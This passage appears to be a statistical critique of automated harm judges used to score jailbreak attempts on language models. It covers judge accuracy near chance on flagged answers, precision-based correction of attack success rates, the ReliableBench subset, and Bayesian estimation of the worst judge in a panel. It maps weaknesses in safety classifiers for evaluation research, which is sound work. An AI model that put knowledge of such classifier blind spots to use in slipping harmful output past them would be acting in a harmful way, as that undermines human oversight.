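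The main accuracy figures come from a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges were right only slightly more often than that. Their accuracy also varied with the category of harm, the style of the output and the model that wrote the answer. For the same kind of request, the HarmBench judge was right about 45 percent of the time on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent on answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the judges' decision thresholds did not solve the problem.

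These figures measure the judges only on answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so they don't show that the judges are useless on all outputs. The researchers asked people to label only flagged answers because most of the others were obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose a judge is right on 99 percent of 900 obvious refusals and 55 percent of 100 flagged answers. Its overall accuracy is almost 95 percent, even though it is close to guessing on the answers that matter most. A hierarchical model fitted only to the flagged answers would likewise describe the judges' errors on those answers, not on outputs in general.

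Human labelers judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers, or 22 percent, to be harmful. (The paper reverses the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but the size of its balanced subset fits these counts.) To correct for false alarms, the researchers multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. If the reported success rate is 50 percent and the judge's precision is 40 percent, the corrected rate is 20 percent. This correction changed which method of testing the models seemed most effective.

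Precision depends on how common harmful answers are, so sharing it across systems is even less safe than sharing sensitivity and specificity. The better judge from the first section has a precision of 47 percent if a tenth of the answers are harmful, but 89 percent if half are. The correction also can't account for harmful answers that the judge missed. Collecting several flagged answers for each harmful request, which the paper also recommends, makes it more likely that at least one is a real failure.

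The researchers also released ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. The judges average 70 percent accuracy on these requests, compared with 57 percent on the full set according to the text and 53 percent according to a figure caption. Some of this improvement is probably luck, since selecting requests by measured accuracy tends to favor those where the judges happened to do well. Shrinking each request's accuracy toward the overall mean before selecting would give a more realistic figure. But a benchmark of requests that are easy to judge could leave out important harms.

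### Estimating the worst judge

Shrinkage improves the estimates for individual judges, but a list of shrunken estimates gives a misleading picture of the whole panel. Take 100 judges whose true sensitivities come from the Beta(32, 8) population, and test each on 10 unsafe items. A typical panel would look like this:

| Values used | Lowest sensitivity | Number of judges below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
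| True sensitivities | 0.62 | 7 |
| Raw rates | 0.40 | 14 |
| Shrunken estimates | 0.72 | 0 |

The raw rates exaggerate the differences between judges because they include chance variation. The shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the true sensitivities. A developer who used the shrunken estimates to check that every judge has a sensitivity of at least 0.70 would approve the whole panel, including about seven judges who fail the requirement.

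Each shrunken estimate is still reasonable as a guess about one judge. A judge who caught 4 of the 10 items has an estimate of 0.72, but the posterior gives a 36 percent probability that the true sensitivity is below 0.70. For a judge who caught 8, that probability is still 5 percent. Adding these probabilities across the panel gives an expected total of about seven judges below 0.70, which the list of estimates does not show.

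To estimate the worst judge's sensitivity, the analyst should work with the posterior draws:

1. Take one draw, which contains a plausible sensitivity for every judge.
2. Record the lowest sensitivity in that draw.
3. Repeat this for all the draws and report an interval for the recorded values.

Different judges will have the lowest value in different posterior draws. The probability that a particular judge is the worst is the share of draws in which that judge has the lowest value. With only 10 items per judge, this probability may not be high for any of them. The developer might then know that some judges are poor but not which ones, and would need to test the most likely candidates on more items.

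The same method works for the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges, or for the panel's spread. When there are few groups, Gelman recommends calculating the standard deviation of the actual groups in each draw. This measures the spread among the judges in the panel, which the data usually determine more precisely than tau, the spread in the population they came from.

Estimates of extremes depend heavily on the assumed shape of the population. If 5 percent of judges came from the flat distribution in the earlier mixture, the average sensitivity would fall only from 0.80 to 0.785, but the typical worst judge in a panel of 100 would have a sensitivity of about 0.14 instead of 0.62. An analyst who reports on the worst judge should therefore compare the results with those from at least one heavier-tailed population, even if the average barely changes.
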